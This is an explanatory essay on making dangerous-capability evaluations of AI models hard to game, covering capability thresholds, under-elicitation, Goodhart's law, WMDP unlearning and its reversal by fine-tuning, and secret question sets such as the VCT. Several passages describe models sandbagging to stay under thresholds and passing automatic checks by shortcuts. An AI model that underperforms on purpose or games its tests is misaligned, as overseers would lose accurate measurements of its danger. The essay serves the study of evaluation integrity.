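# Dangerous-Capability Evaluations That Are Hard to Game

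## What it means to game a dangerous-capability test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, lists several such capabilities, including hacking, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, psychological manipulation, autonomous action, and AI research itself. Some tests are exams with fixed questions. Others give the system a computer and a task, such as finding the flaw in a piece of software, and a program checks the result. Specialists may also probe a system by hand, or researchers may compare how far people get with and without it.

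Developers run many of these tests on their own models, and the results affect whether and how they may release those models. Developers therefore have an incentive to get favorable scores, and a score can change without the model becoming any more or less dangerous.

### What hangs on a score

Test scores usually affect decisions through a threshold, a capability level at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have such policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds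 of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing such a model. A model at the Critical level brings a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. The framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards fit for that level.

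In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it tightened its controls before making a final decision. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so, and that the company had delayed parts of its development and release while it strengthened its protections. OpenAI's launch documentation lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of everything the model does, and an alignment test that can block internal use, all of which take time and money.

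Capability thresholds are described in words, so someone has to judge whether a test score meets them. OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, for example, refers to attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and no percentage on a test is equivalent to that. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. Some thresholds have not been set yet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that lists capabilities that could pose serious risks but did not yet have exact thresholds. Developers can also change the wording. In August 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the levels in it.

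### Testing what a model can do, and testing what stops it

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it has the ability but refused to use it, since developers train their released models to turn down harmful requests. To separate the two, testers use a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. This version's capability is what matters for a threshold, because somebody who steals the model or gets around its refusals gains roughly the same capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, count access to models without safety training among the advantages that testers may have over attackers. They add that this advantage depends on how well the model is secured, and they rate that security as poor.

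Safeguard tests measure whether the released product's refusals, filters and monitoring hold up against someone trying to misuse it. *Path to Astra* reports both safeguard and capability results. On a set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Astra was also much better at hacking than Sol, so its higher refusal rate is not a sign of weaker capability. OpenAI measured capability using the access it plans to give defenders under a programme called Daybreak Blue, rather than the default configuration.

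A third explanation for a low score is that the testers did not try hard enough. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the best it can do, through prompting, tools, more computing time or further training. Under-elicitation is doing too little of this, so that the score falls below what a determined user would reach. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type on a public test called CyberSecEval 2. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, and it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

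Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can give only a lower bound on capability, never an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model. *The Singapore Consensus* makes a weaker claim, that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a harmful capability. Barnett and Thiergart grant that when the worry is misuse by people, testers could in principle do without an upper bound, as long as they are better than the attackers at eliciting the capability, but doubt that testers currently are. When the worry is a model acting on its own, beating human attackers is not enough, since the model might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit.

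### Who pushes the score, and which way

Three parties can move a score: the developer, the training process and the model.

A developer that wants to release a model benefits from a low danger score. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, relays OpenAI's statement that suspending the training and testing of its most capable models for safety work hurt its competitive position, and that it made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A developer can lower the score by allowing the model fewer attempts or simpler tools, or by ending the testing a week earlier. This can happen without dishonesty, since less testing also costs less. A company that sells security tools may also like to advertise a strong hacking score, but near a threshold a low score is more convenient.

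Training mostly pushes scores upward. Developers reward models for success at tasks, as scored by a program or another model. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, analyse this with an economic model of employment contracts. Good work has N separate qualities, the evaluation covers only K of them, and the system has limited effort to spread over all N. Let w be the true worth of a quality, r the reward the evaluation attaches to it, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, the degree to which the evaluation steers behaviour. The system then weights a covered quality at λr + (1 − λ)w and an uncovered one at only (1 − λ)w. With λ at one half and rewards equal to true worth, every uncovered quality counts for half its true worth, so the system shifts effort away from it.

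Their cleanest results assume that effort pays off similarly across qualities, and the proof is about trained systems in general, but it also bears on danger tests. If the reward depends only on whether a system passes a check, training favours any method that passes. A model trained this way may use a shortcut to pass the automatic check in a hacking test, and the score will then overstate its skill. Refusal training pushes the score down instead, which is one more reason to test a helpful-only version.

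A model may recognise a test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a catalogue of such behaviours, points out that a model able to suppress its performance could stay under a threshold and so avoid the restrictions that apply above it. A model trying to succeed could instead cheat to get a higher score.

A test can understate a risk or overstate it. Understating it is worse, because a dangerous model may be released without safeguards. Overstating it also does harm, because it delays useful systems and keeps them from people such as network defenders. Both errors can occur in the same test. If memorised answers raise a score and weak elicitation lowers it, the result may be close to the truth by accident, and nobody could tell from the score alone.

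### Goodhart's law and its four forms

Gaming a capability test means moving its score without a matching change in the capability or risk the score stands for, whether or not anyone intends it. Goodhart's law explains why one should expect this. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The better-known paraphrase, which *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) credits to Marilyn Strathern, is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Both versions are loose, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms.

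*Regressional* Goodhart comes from measurement error. A score reflects both capability and luck, so selecting models by score also selects for luck. If a developer trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest hacking score, that score is low partly because the version is weaker at hacking and partly because it was unlucky on the test. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this form is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

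In the *extremal* form, a relationship that held over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is too strong for it. Capability tests have a similar limit. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, so its score cannot rise further even if its capability does. Many tests are close to this limit. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a study of sixty widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores were so close that the differences meant little.

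*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the score, or something that feeds into it, in a way that breaks the score's link to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with answer length. Long answers tend to be better because informed writers have more to say, so an automatic grader may come to favour length. If such a grader marks a model's written answers on virology, training the model to write at length will raise its marks without changing its knowledge of virology. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, is also a form of causal Goodhart, since it supplies the answers directly.

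In the last form, *adversarial* gaming, another agent with its own goals knows how the score will be used and acts accordingly. Examples would be a developer that stops eliciting as the score nears a threshold, or a model that sandbags. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this form out of its experiments because the models of 2022 were too weak for such strategies. By 2025, OpenAI's framework listed sandbagging as a research topic. The framework calls for finding a test method that overcomes sandbagging, or else assuming a cautious upper bound instead of using the measured score.

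The four categories often occur together and have similar symptoms. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that, for language models, the categories are candidate analogues, not diagnoses. For instance, bad luck, weak elicitation and sandbagging explain an unexpectedly low score equally well, and telling them apart requires separate evidence of the mechanism.

### Twenty candidates and one release

Of the four forms, only the regressional one can be calculated exactly. Manheim and Garrabrant write the score as the true value plus normally distributed noise. Suppose a developer has twenty candidate versions of a model. Their true capabilities vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the test adds independent noise, also with a standard deviation of 5. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.07 points. The lowest of twenty draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87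 standard deviations below the mean, which here is about 13.2 points. True differences account for half the variance in the scores (25 of 50), so about 6.6 points of that gap reflect lower capability and the rest is noise.

| Candidates tested | Lowest score, points below average | Part that is real |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 8.9 |

Suppose the threshold is 10 points below the average, and only candidates that fall below it may be released without extra safeguards. The chance that at least one of the twenty scores below the threshold is about 81%. Yet a candidate that scored 13.2 points below the average has only about a one-in-six chance of truly being below the threshold. This can happen without any cheating, because we would want a careful developer to release the version that looks safest. If the developer instead presents the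 highest-scoring of the twenty to show what it can do, the same 6.6 points of luck exaggerate its capability.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this form the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects it. In the example, the correction halves the chosen score's distance from the candidates' average. This requires knowing that average and the size of the noise, and an outsider who sees only the chosen model's score knows neither. A simpler fix is to test the chosen model again. The luck does not carry over to the new run, so the score moves back by an average of 6.6 points.

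Assuming normal noise is also optimistic, because selecting on the score then still reduces capability somewhat. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm. If test runs occasionally crash and record a zero, then with enough candidates the lowest score will belong to a crashed run, and choosing by score will be no better than choosing at random.

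### The price of moving a score

Any test score can change for the wrong reasons, but a test resists gaming to the degree that the easiest way to change its score is to change the capability itself. A model can raise its score on a published virology exam by learning virology or by having the answers in its training data. Having the answers is far easier, so the exam has little resistance to inflated scores. A test in which experts ask a model to break into well-protected software through undiscovered flaws has much more. OpenAI ran such assessments on Astra, against a browser and an operating system, and the model produced working attacks. It's hard to see how faking that could be easier than being able to do it. But the same test has almost no resistance to deflated scores, because giving the model less time or poorer tools is enough to lower the result. Resistance therefore has to be judged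 separately for each party that might game the test and for each direction the score could move.

Manheim's paper lists general remedies for gaming, all of which have drawbacks. One is secrecy, which works because people cannot aim at a measure they do not know. It becomes less effective with use, as participants infer from the results what the measure contains, and it reduces trust, because the people subject to the measure cannot check whether it is fair. Manheim thinks secrecy works best when each measure is used only once, as with new exam papers every year. In dangerous-capability tests, secrecy also has no effect on testers who stop too early.

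Randomisation makes gaming less worthwhile, since nobody knows in advance which parts will count. However, the weights then no longer follow importance, and participants may find the outcome arbitrary. Using several measures also helps, because a trick that changes one will often not affect the others. In the example of the twenty candidates, averaging two tests with independent noise raises the real share of the gap from one half to two thirds. If the tests share a fault, such as the same weak elicitation, their errors are not independent, and averaging does not remove the fault. Manheim adds that a compound measure is harder to game, but that its designers also find it harder to foresee how people will game it.

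Manheim also recommends pre-gaming, in which designers imagine how they would cheat on a proposed measure before they adopt it. Another remedy is to use a measure as a limit, as capability thresholds already do, so that nobody gains by going beyond it. The drawback, which Manheim takes from Steven Shorrock, is that people treat the limit as a target. After a regulation capped flight crews' duty hours, airlines scheduled their crews as close to the cap as they could. Similarly, a developer has little reason to manipulate the score of a model that is far from a threshold, but much more when a few points decide whether the model crosses it.

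How well a test resists gaming depends on what changes the score, who can change it, what they would have to give up to do so, and whether the risk changes with it. OpenAI's leaders have proposed basing shared thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. A developer could hardly worsen its model's predictions without worsening its product, which discourages manipulating the model itself. The reported value is easier to manipulate because, according to InfoCom, the published figures come from the company's internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist also concedes that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, so the danger could grow while the measure stayed the same.

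ExploitBench uses publicly known software flaws, so Astra's perfect score may have come partly from memory. OpenAI had the same concern and built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two undisclosed flaws, which it could not have remembered from published reports. With only 20 items, a success rate of one half would have a standard error of about 11 points from the choice of items alone. The set is also internal, so outsiders have to take the result on trust. Still, the newer items make it much harder for memory to inflate a score. They don't protect against a score that is too low, which a tester could produce just by giving the model fewer attempts.

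## A public question set: the WMDP benchmark

The simplest kind of dangerous-capability test is an exam, and a widely used public one is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Every model gets the same fixed set of questions, which anyone can download. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released it in *The WMDP Benchmark* because developers were testing for hazardous knowledge with private questions, which outsiders could not use to study safeguards. They also published a method for lowering a model's score on the WMDP questions. The same set was therefore both the measure of hazardous knowledge and the target for removing it, which is the situation Goodhart's law applies to.

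### What the questions measure

The set in current use has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. One version of the paper counts 4,157. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The set cost more than $200,000 to produce.

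Li and colleagues chose questions that test knowledge leading up to the most dangerous information, closely related to it or forming one component of it. They left out the most dangerous information itself because publishing it would help attackers. This is why the name includes the word "proxy". A model that knows the related material well probably also knows much of the dangerous material, but the public questions don't test that directly.

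Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but that one with a high score isn't necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine the facts into the steps a weapon requires. They suggest treating a high score as a reason for fuller testing, for instance by biosecurity experts. They also concede that many biology questions came from open-access papers that models had probably seen in training, so a model could recall a fact without understanding it.

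On this reading, a low score is the reassuring result, and a low score is what their method produces.

### Lowering the score

Unlearning means training a finished model so that it loses selected knowledge. Unlike refusal training, it was supposed to remove the knowledge itself, so that people couldn't get it by bypassing the model's refusals.

Li and colleagues' method trains the model to minimise the sum of two penalties, L = L_forget + α·L_retain. On hazardous texts, L_forget pushes the model's internal activity away from its normal course. On ordinary Wikipedia text, L_retain penalises any departure from the original model, and α sets the weight of that penalty. One version of the paper calls the method CUT. Later researchers used a version called RMU, which they credit to the same paper. The training never used the benchmark questions, but for biology it did use the papers the question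 writers had worked from.

Li and colleagues applied CUT to Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and its cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%. Its average score on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, because most of those subjects are unrelated to what CUT targets. But its score on MMLU's virology questions, which cover harmless introductory material, fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below chance.

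Li and colleagues also tried to get the knowledge back. A simple classifier trained to predict the answers from the model's internal activity did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for a way around the safeguards failed on the two questions they tried, though it had quickly succeeded on the original model. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples) did restore the cybersecurity score. They proposed the method for models that stay on the developer's servers, not for models that anyone can download and retrain.

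### What came back

Later in 2024, Łucki, Wei and colleagues looked at RMU more closely in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. RMU had lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. When they fine-tuned the model on ten examples from the material set aside as harmless, which by design excludes the knowledge that the exam tests, its biology score rose to 61.6%.

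That is 92% of the drop, or about 400 more questions answered correctly. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model the answers to 400 questions, so it must already have had most of them. Another of their techniques didn't change the model's parameters, so it couldn't have taught the model anything, yet it raised the score to 64.7%, slightly above the original score. Łucki and colleagues conclude that current unlearning methods mostly hide hazardous knowledge rather than erase it.

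They ran the same comparison on a model trained simply to refuse questions on these topics. It scored 27.9%, even though the scoring ignored written refusals and took whichever answer the model rated most probable. After the same ten-example treatment, it scored 57.0%. By this measure, RMU was no more durable than refusal training. RMU did do better when answers were read directly from the model's internal activity, which gave 31.8% after RMU but 48.2% after refusal training.

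All these figures come from multiple-choice questions, where a change in how a model picks letters might be mistaken for a change in knowledge. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) removed the answer choices from 70 WMDP questions and had another model grade the written answers. They used other unlearning methods, and they too found that further training on public text that did not contain the answers could bring the knowledge back. They concluded that the methods suppress what a model outputs without removing its knowledge.

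These results are from 2024 and cover small models, and better methods may exist. But they show how little training it takes to lower a WMDP score. CUT needed at most a thousand updates to three of the model's layers. A developer could run it, see the score fall to near chance, and report in good faith that the knowledge was gone.

### The withheld questions

The best evidence for WMDP comes from questions that Li and colleagues did not publish. While building the biology part, they removed 122 questions as too sensitive and kept them as a small held-out set, secret from developers and out of training data. Zephyr-7B and a larger model, Yi-34B, each got about the same share right on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. Li and colleagues take this to suggest that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

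If unlearning had affected only the particular topics in the public questions, scores on the withheld questions would have stayed high. Instead, they fell by more than 30 points. With 122 questions, the standard error is about 4 points, so the agreement between the two sets is approximate, but the drop is much larger than that error. The public questions therefore seem to be a good proxy for more sensitive questions of the same kind.

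Comparing scores on the public and secret sets can't show whether unlearning removed the knowledge. Both sets offer four choices, and in both a program records which letter the model rates most probable. If unlearning left every fact in place and only disrupted the model when a question touched on dangerous biology, both scores would fall, just as they would if the facts were gone. The recovery experiments can tell these cases apart, because they change the model's condition and test whether the answers return.

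Two question sets by the same writers can also share a fault. If the writers tended to make the right answer longer than the wrong ones, a model could exploit that habit equally well in both sets, and its scores would still agree.

### Answering without the question

The public biology questions do have that fault. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right. They also showed three models the four answers without the question. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the questions, because its knowledge ends in December 2023, according to its developer, and WMDP came out in March 2024.

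The three models had 405 correct answers in common, out of 1,273 questions (31.8%). If their successes had been independent, they would have shared only about 179. Something in the wording of those 405 questions makes the answer guessable.

A model that guesses the right answer from the choices alone may still be using real knowledge. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), whose *BenchMarker* toolkit finds flaws in multiple-choice tests, give the example of a question whose choices are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might reason that the other three don't break down, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the can for the right reason. BenchMarker therefore has models guess the missing question too, and counts a correct answer as a shortcut only when the model guesses the question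 wrong. Balepur and colleagues audited twelve benchmarks but not WMDP, so it is still unknown how many of the 405 are shortcuts in this stricter sense.

O'Brien and colleagues built two harder versions of the biology part. For one, they dropped the 405 questions and kept the other 868. Based on their figures, the three models would get between 27% and 34% of these right without seeing the question, which is close to chance. The scores are this low partly because the researchers chose which questions to drop using the same three models' successes, so a fourth model might do better.

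In the other version, a program measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Because the model never sees the answers side by side, this doesn't work for questions with answers such as "all of the above", so O'Brien and colleagues removed 197 questions and kept 1,076.

The shortcuts also change what a very low score means. A model that knew nothing about dangerous biology but was good at exams should get well over 25%, since choosing the longest answer gets 46%. The RMU model got 29.9%. A 7-billion-parameter model may not be good at this sort of guessing, but RMU seems more likely to have interfered with everything the model does on the topic than to have removed its knowledge. Łucki and colleagues similarly describe RMU as adding persistent noise inside the model once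 it detects a hazardous context.

### Taking the knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to change the capability itself by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text on dangerous biology. Their stronger filter discarded any document that contained at least two of 6,178 listed technical terms, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from the final stage. A weaker filter passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier for a second check. Even the most thorough use of that classifier added less than 1% to the training computation, and filtering hardly changed scores on general tests.

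| Biology questions | Unfiltered model | Strongly filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% |
| The 405 guessable ones | 73.3% | 49.1% |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% |
| The 1,076 with answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |

When a program scores each answer separately, the filtered model performs at chance. The same model scores almost 40% on the full exam and gets nearly half of the guessable questions right. A model that doesn't know the subject can therefore score well above 25% on the standard version of the test.

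O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were less familiar with multiple-choice exams. They trained an unfiltered model and a filtered one further on almost 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, with biology-related material removed. Each model gained about 2 points on the 868 questions, so the gap remained.

They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biology papers related to the exam. The models remained substantially resistant throughout. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not improve their scores. These results differ greatly from those for RMU and its ten examples, though the models and training set-ups also differ.

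Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues applied to their own finished models, is a closer comparison. Like RMU, it scrambles a model's processing of harmful text. Before any tampering, circuit breaking gave slightly lower multiple-choice scores than filtering did, but fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid it. A developer who relied only on the multiple-choice score would have chosen the safeguard that was easier to remove.

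In one of their failed experiments, O'Brien and colleagues tried to make the filtered models even more ignorant by training them on biology papers that another model had rewritten to be false. Scores rose on several tests instead. False papers shouldn't teach correct answers, and the researchers suspect that the biology-like text helped the models exploit cues in the exam, which would raise scores without adding knowledge.

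Filtering also has limits. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge is not much for a serious adversary, although they expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power. The filtered models could also use information they were given. They did well on 1,000 new questions that each came with a passage containing the answer, and a model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself.

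O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model probably adds little when a person could easily find the dangerous information by searching. That seems right for someone looking up a fact, but less so for a novice who needs help understanding the search results. WMDP can't settle this because it is a closed-book test. Circuit breaking did make it harder for models to use the supplied passages, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

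The two ways of lowering the score also differ greatly in cost. Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer with a finished model would have to start again. O'Brien and colleagues trained all their models from scratch under a computing contract worth $476,000, and those models were small. Unlearning takes a short extra run on an existing model. It is therefore the cheaper way to lower a WMDP score, but it leaves the knowledge in the model, so the benchmark is very easy to game toward a lower score.

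### WMDP in 2026

WMDP is still in use. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (11 May 2026) includes it among the tests of Code World Model (CWM), a programming model with 32 billion parameters that Meta released for anyone to download. Meta compared CWM with three open models already available and argued that releasing it would add little risk if it was no more capable than those models. The other tests included private sets of biology questions and practical hacking tasks.

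CWM scored 64.6% on the chemistry part of WMDP, and the other models scored between 65.9% and 76.5%. The table shows the biology and cybersecurity results beside those from two more practical tests. In BioLP-Bench, a model has to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol and explain it in its own words. Cybench consists of 40 hacking challenges, and Meta gave every model ten attempts at each one.

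| Model | WMDP biology | BioLP-Bench | WMDP cybersecurity | Cybench tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | 78.1% | 17.7% | 63.6% | 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 12.5% | 69.0% | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 25.0% | 61.4% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 15.9% | 70.5% | 7 |

CWM has the lowest biology score. Its cybersecurity score is higher than gpt-oss-120b's, but by less than the margin of error. This fits Meta's conclusion that CWM is roughly level with its peers or behind them.

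The models rank differently on WMDP than on the practical tests. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b are level on WMDP biology, but gpt-oss-120b did far better at finding faults in protocols. In cybersecurity, Llama 4 Maverick has the best WMDP score and solved the fewest Cybench tasks, although the difference (7 against 11 out of 40) could easily be chance. Scores on WMDP biology are also nearing the maximum. GPT-4, the strongest model that Li and colleagues tested in 2024, scored 81.6%, and all three of Meta's comparison models now exceed that.

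Meta did not fine-tune any of the models to bring out hidden abilities. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and said it intends to explore such fine-tuning in future evaluations. This is a serious omission for a model that anyone can download and retrain, as the history of RMU shows. It weakens Meta's argument only to a limited extent, because 78.1% is too high a score for a model whose biology knowledge has been suppressed, and because Meta claims only that CWM is no more dangerous than what people can already get. Still, if safety training had lowered the four models' scores by different amounts, fine-tuning could change their ranking.

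CWM's biology score is good evidence that the model knows much of the material or can guess it, but weak evidence that it could help anyone build a weapon. The score was a good reason to run harder tests, as Meta did. Without an explanation for the low score, a result of 30% would have shown only that the model wasn't choosing the right letters. A developer could convincingly argue that the model lacked the knowledge by showing that the training data had been filtered from the start, that the score stayed low after retraining, and that the model also did badly when a program scored each answer separately.

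## Secret and renewed question sets

The WMDP questions are public, which makes the test easier to game. Test writers can guard against this by keeping questions secret or replacing them regularly. The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) are secret. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists the VCT as one of the three most common publicly described tests of biological risk.

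### Questions from failed experiments

SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics and tests AI models, published the VCT in 2025 with the Center for AI Safety. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Each had at least a year of graduate research experience, and the average was almost six years. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio also tried the questions on non-experts with web search and dropped the ones they could answer. That left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image.

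A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the cause or the next step. It tests tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that researchers learn more from colleagues than from textbooks. The questions cover methods with both peaceful and harmful uses, but SecureBio left out general laboratory methods and a small amount of material it judged too hazardous. The VCT is therefore a proxy, as WMDP is. SecureBio notes that the test covers standard techniques that researchers use every day and doesn't measure hazard as such.

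Guessing helps much less in SecureBio's multiple-response format than on WMDP, because a model has to select all the correct answers and no wrong ones to get the mark. If a question lists five possible answers and a model selects or rejects each at random, it has a 1 in 32 chance of getting the question right, compared with 1 in 4 on WMDP. Clues in the wording also help less, since a single wrong choice means no mark for the question.

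### Reading a score above the experts'

For comparison, SecureBio gave virologists questions in their declared specialities. They averaged 22.1%. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* adds that they got this score even with access to the internet. The table shows SecureBio's results for three models at the test's launch and two later ones. The last column compares each expert with the model on the questions that expert answered.

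| Model | VCT score | Experts it outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release, April 2026) | 52.0% | all |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54% | all |

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the GPT-5.6 Sol figure, the latest that SecureBio has reported in detail. The first model to beat the median expert on the VCT was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, more than a year before the test existed.

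An expert average of 22.1% looks oddly low for questions that experts wrote. It is low partly because an expert gets credit for a question only by judging every listed answer correctly. If each question lists five possible answers and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, the expert gets only 0.74⁵, or about 22%, of the questions entirely right. On the same assumptions, a score of 54% corresponds to judging 88% of the answers correctly. The gap between experts and models is real but smaller than it appears from the raw scores.

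Another explanation, from SecureBio, is that each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and a single virologist often misses that consensus. A model has learned from papers, forums and patents across the field, so consulting it is a little like consulting many colleagues. Some keys may also be wrong. SecureBio found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer. If the models are right in those cases, a perfect model would score below 100%, by an unknown amount.

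Small differences between models' scores mean little. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, from at least ten runs. That margin is too narrow to include the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which adds a standard error of about 2.8 points on a 322-question test. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered the same questions, so the comparison between them is more precise than this error implies, but a gap of 2 points is still slight. The test has also changed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, uses a version with 279 questions and an expert average of 21.1%, so scores from the two versions are only roughly comparable.

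### Who gets to see the questions

Evaluators keep question sets secret mainly to prevent contamination, since developers collect training data from the web and could pick up published questions. Publishing the questions and answers would also give people expert advice on methods that could be misused.

SecureBio has published the precautions it takes with its tests. It puts canary strings, which are unique sequences of characters, into the files. If one turns up on a public website or in a training set, the questions have probably leaked too. SecureBio forbids developers to train on any part of its tests. When it runs a private test for a developer, it withholds the solutions and reports only overall scores, so that the developer can't work on particular questions. It also keeps some tasks that nobody outside the organisation sees, and regularly compares models' scores on these with their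 scores on the rest.

Comparing a model's scores on shared and withheld questions would catch a large leak but could easily miss a small one. Suppose a test has 300 shared questions and 100 withheld ones, and a model gets about half of each right. The difference between its two scores has a standard error of almost 6 points. A leak that raised the shared score by 5 points would be indistinguishable from chance.

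Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, quoted in TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, describes the VCT as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", an industry body. The public can't see the questions, which protects against accidental contamination, but the protection against a developer that has a copy is mostly contractual. A developer has little reason to break such a contract to make its model look more dangerous. It might be more tempted to use the questions to check which safety training lowers the score.

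### What a random draw can reward

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to explain why secrecy should help. In the game, an evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks. A developer then picks the model it expects to score highest, and the evaluator runs the test. Every task that matters to society has a weight, μ, which reflects how often people encounter it. The evaluator wants good average performance under these weights but knows only some of the tasks.

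If the evaluator announces a fixed set, ability at anything outside it doesn't affect the score, so the developer has no incentive to improve that ability. Truong and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can always fix this. If a lower-scoring model excels at an important enough task outside the set, it is the best model for society, but the developer still chooses the top scorer. The proof shows that a fixed set can fail, but not how badly it fails in practice. Where skills overlap, a model that improves at the published tasks will also improve at some unpublished ones.

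Now suppose the evaluator keeps its set secret and draws one task from it at random. The developer has to guess what might come up. Call its guess π, the chance it gives to each task. Its best choice is the model with the highest average under π, and society's loss from that choice is at most

4B · TV(μ, π).

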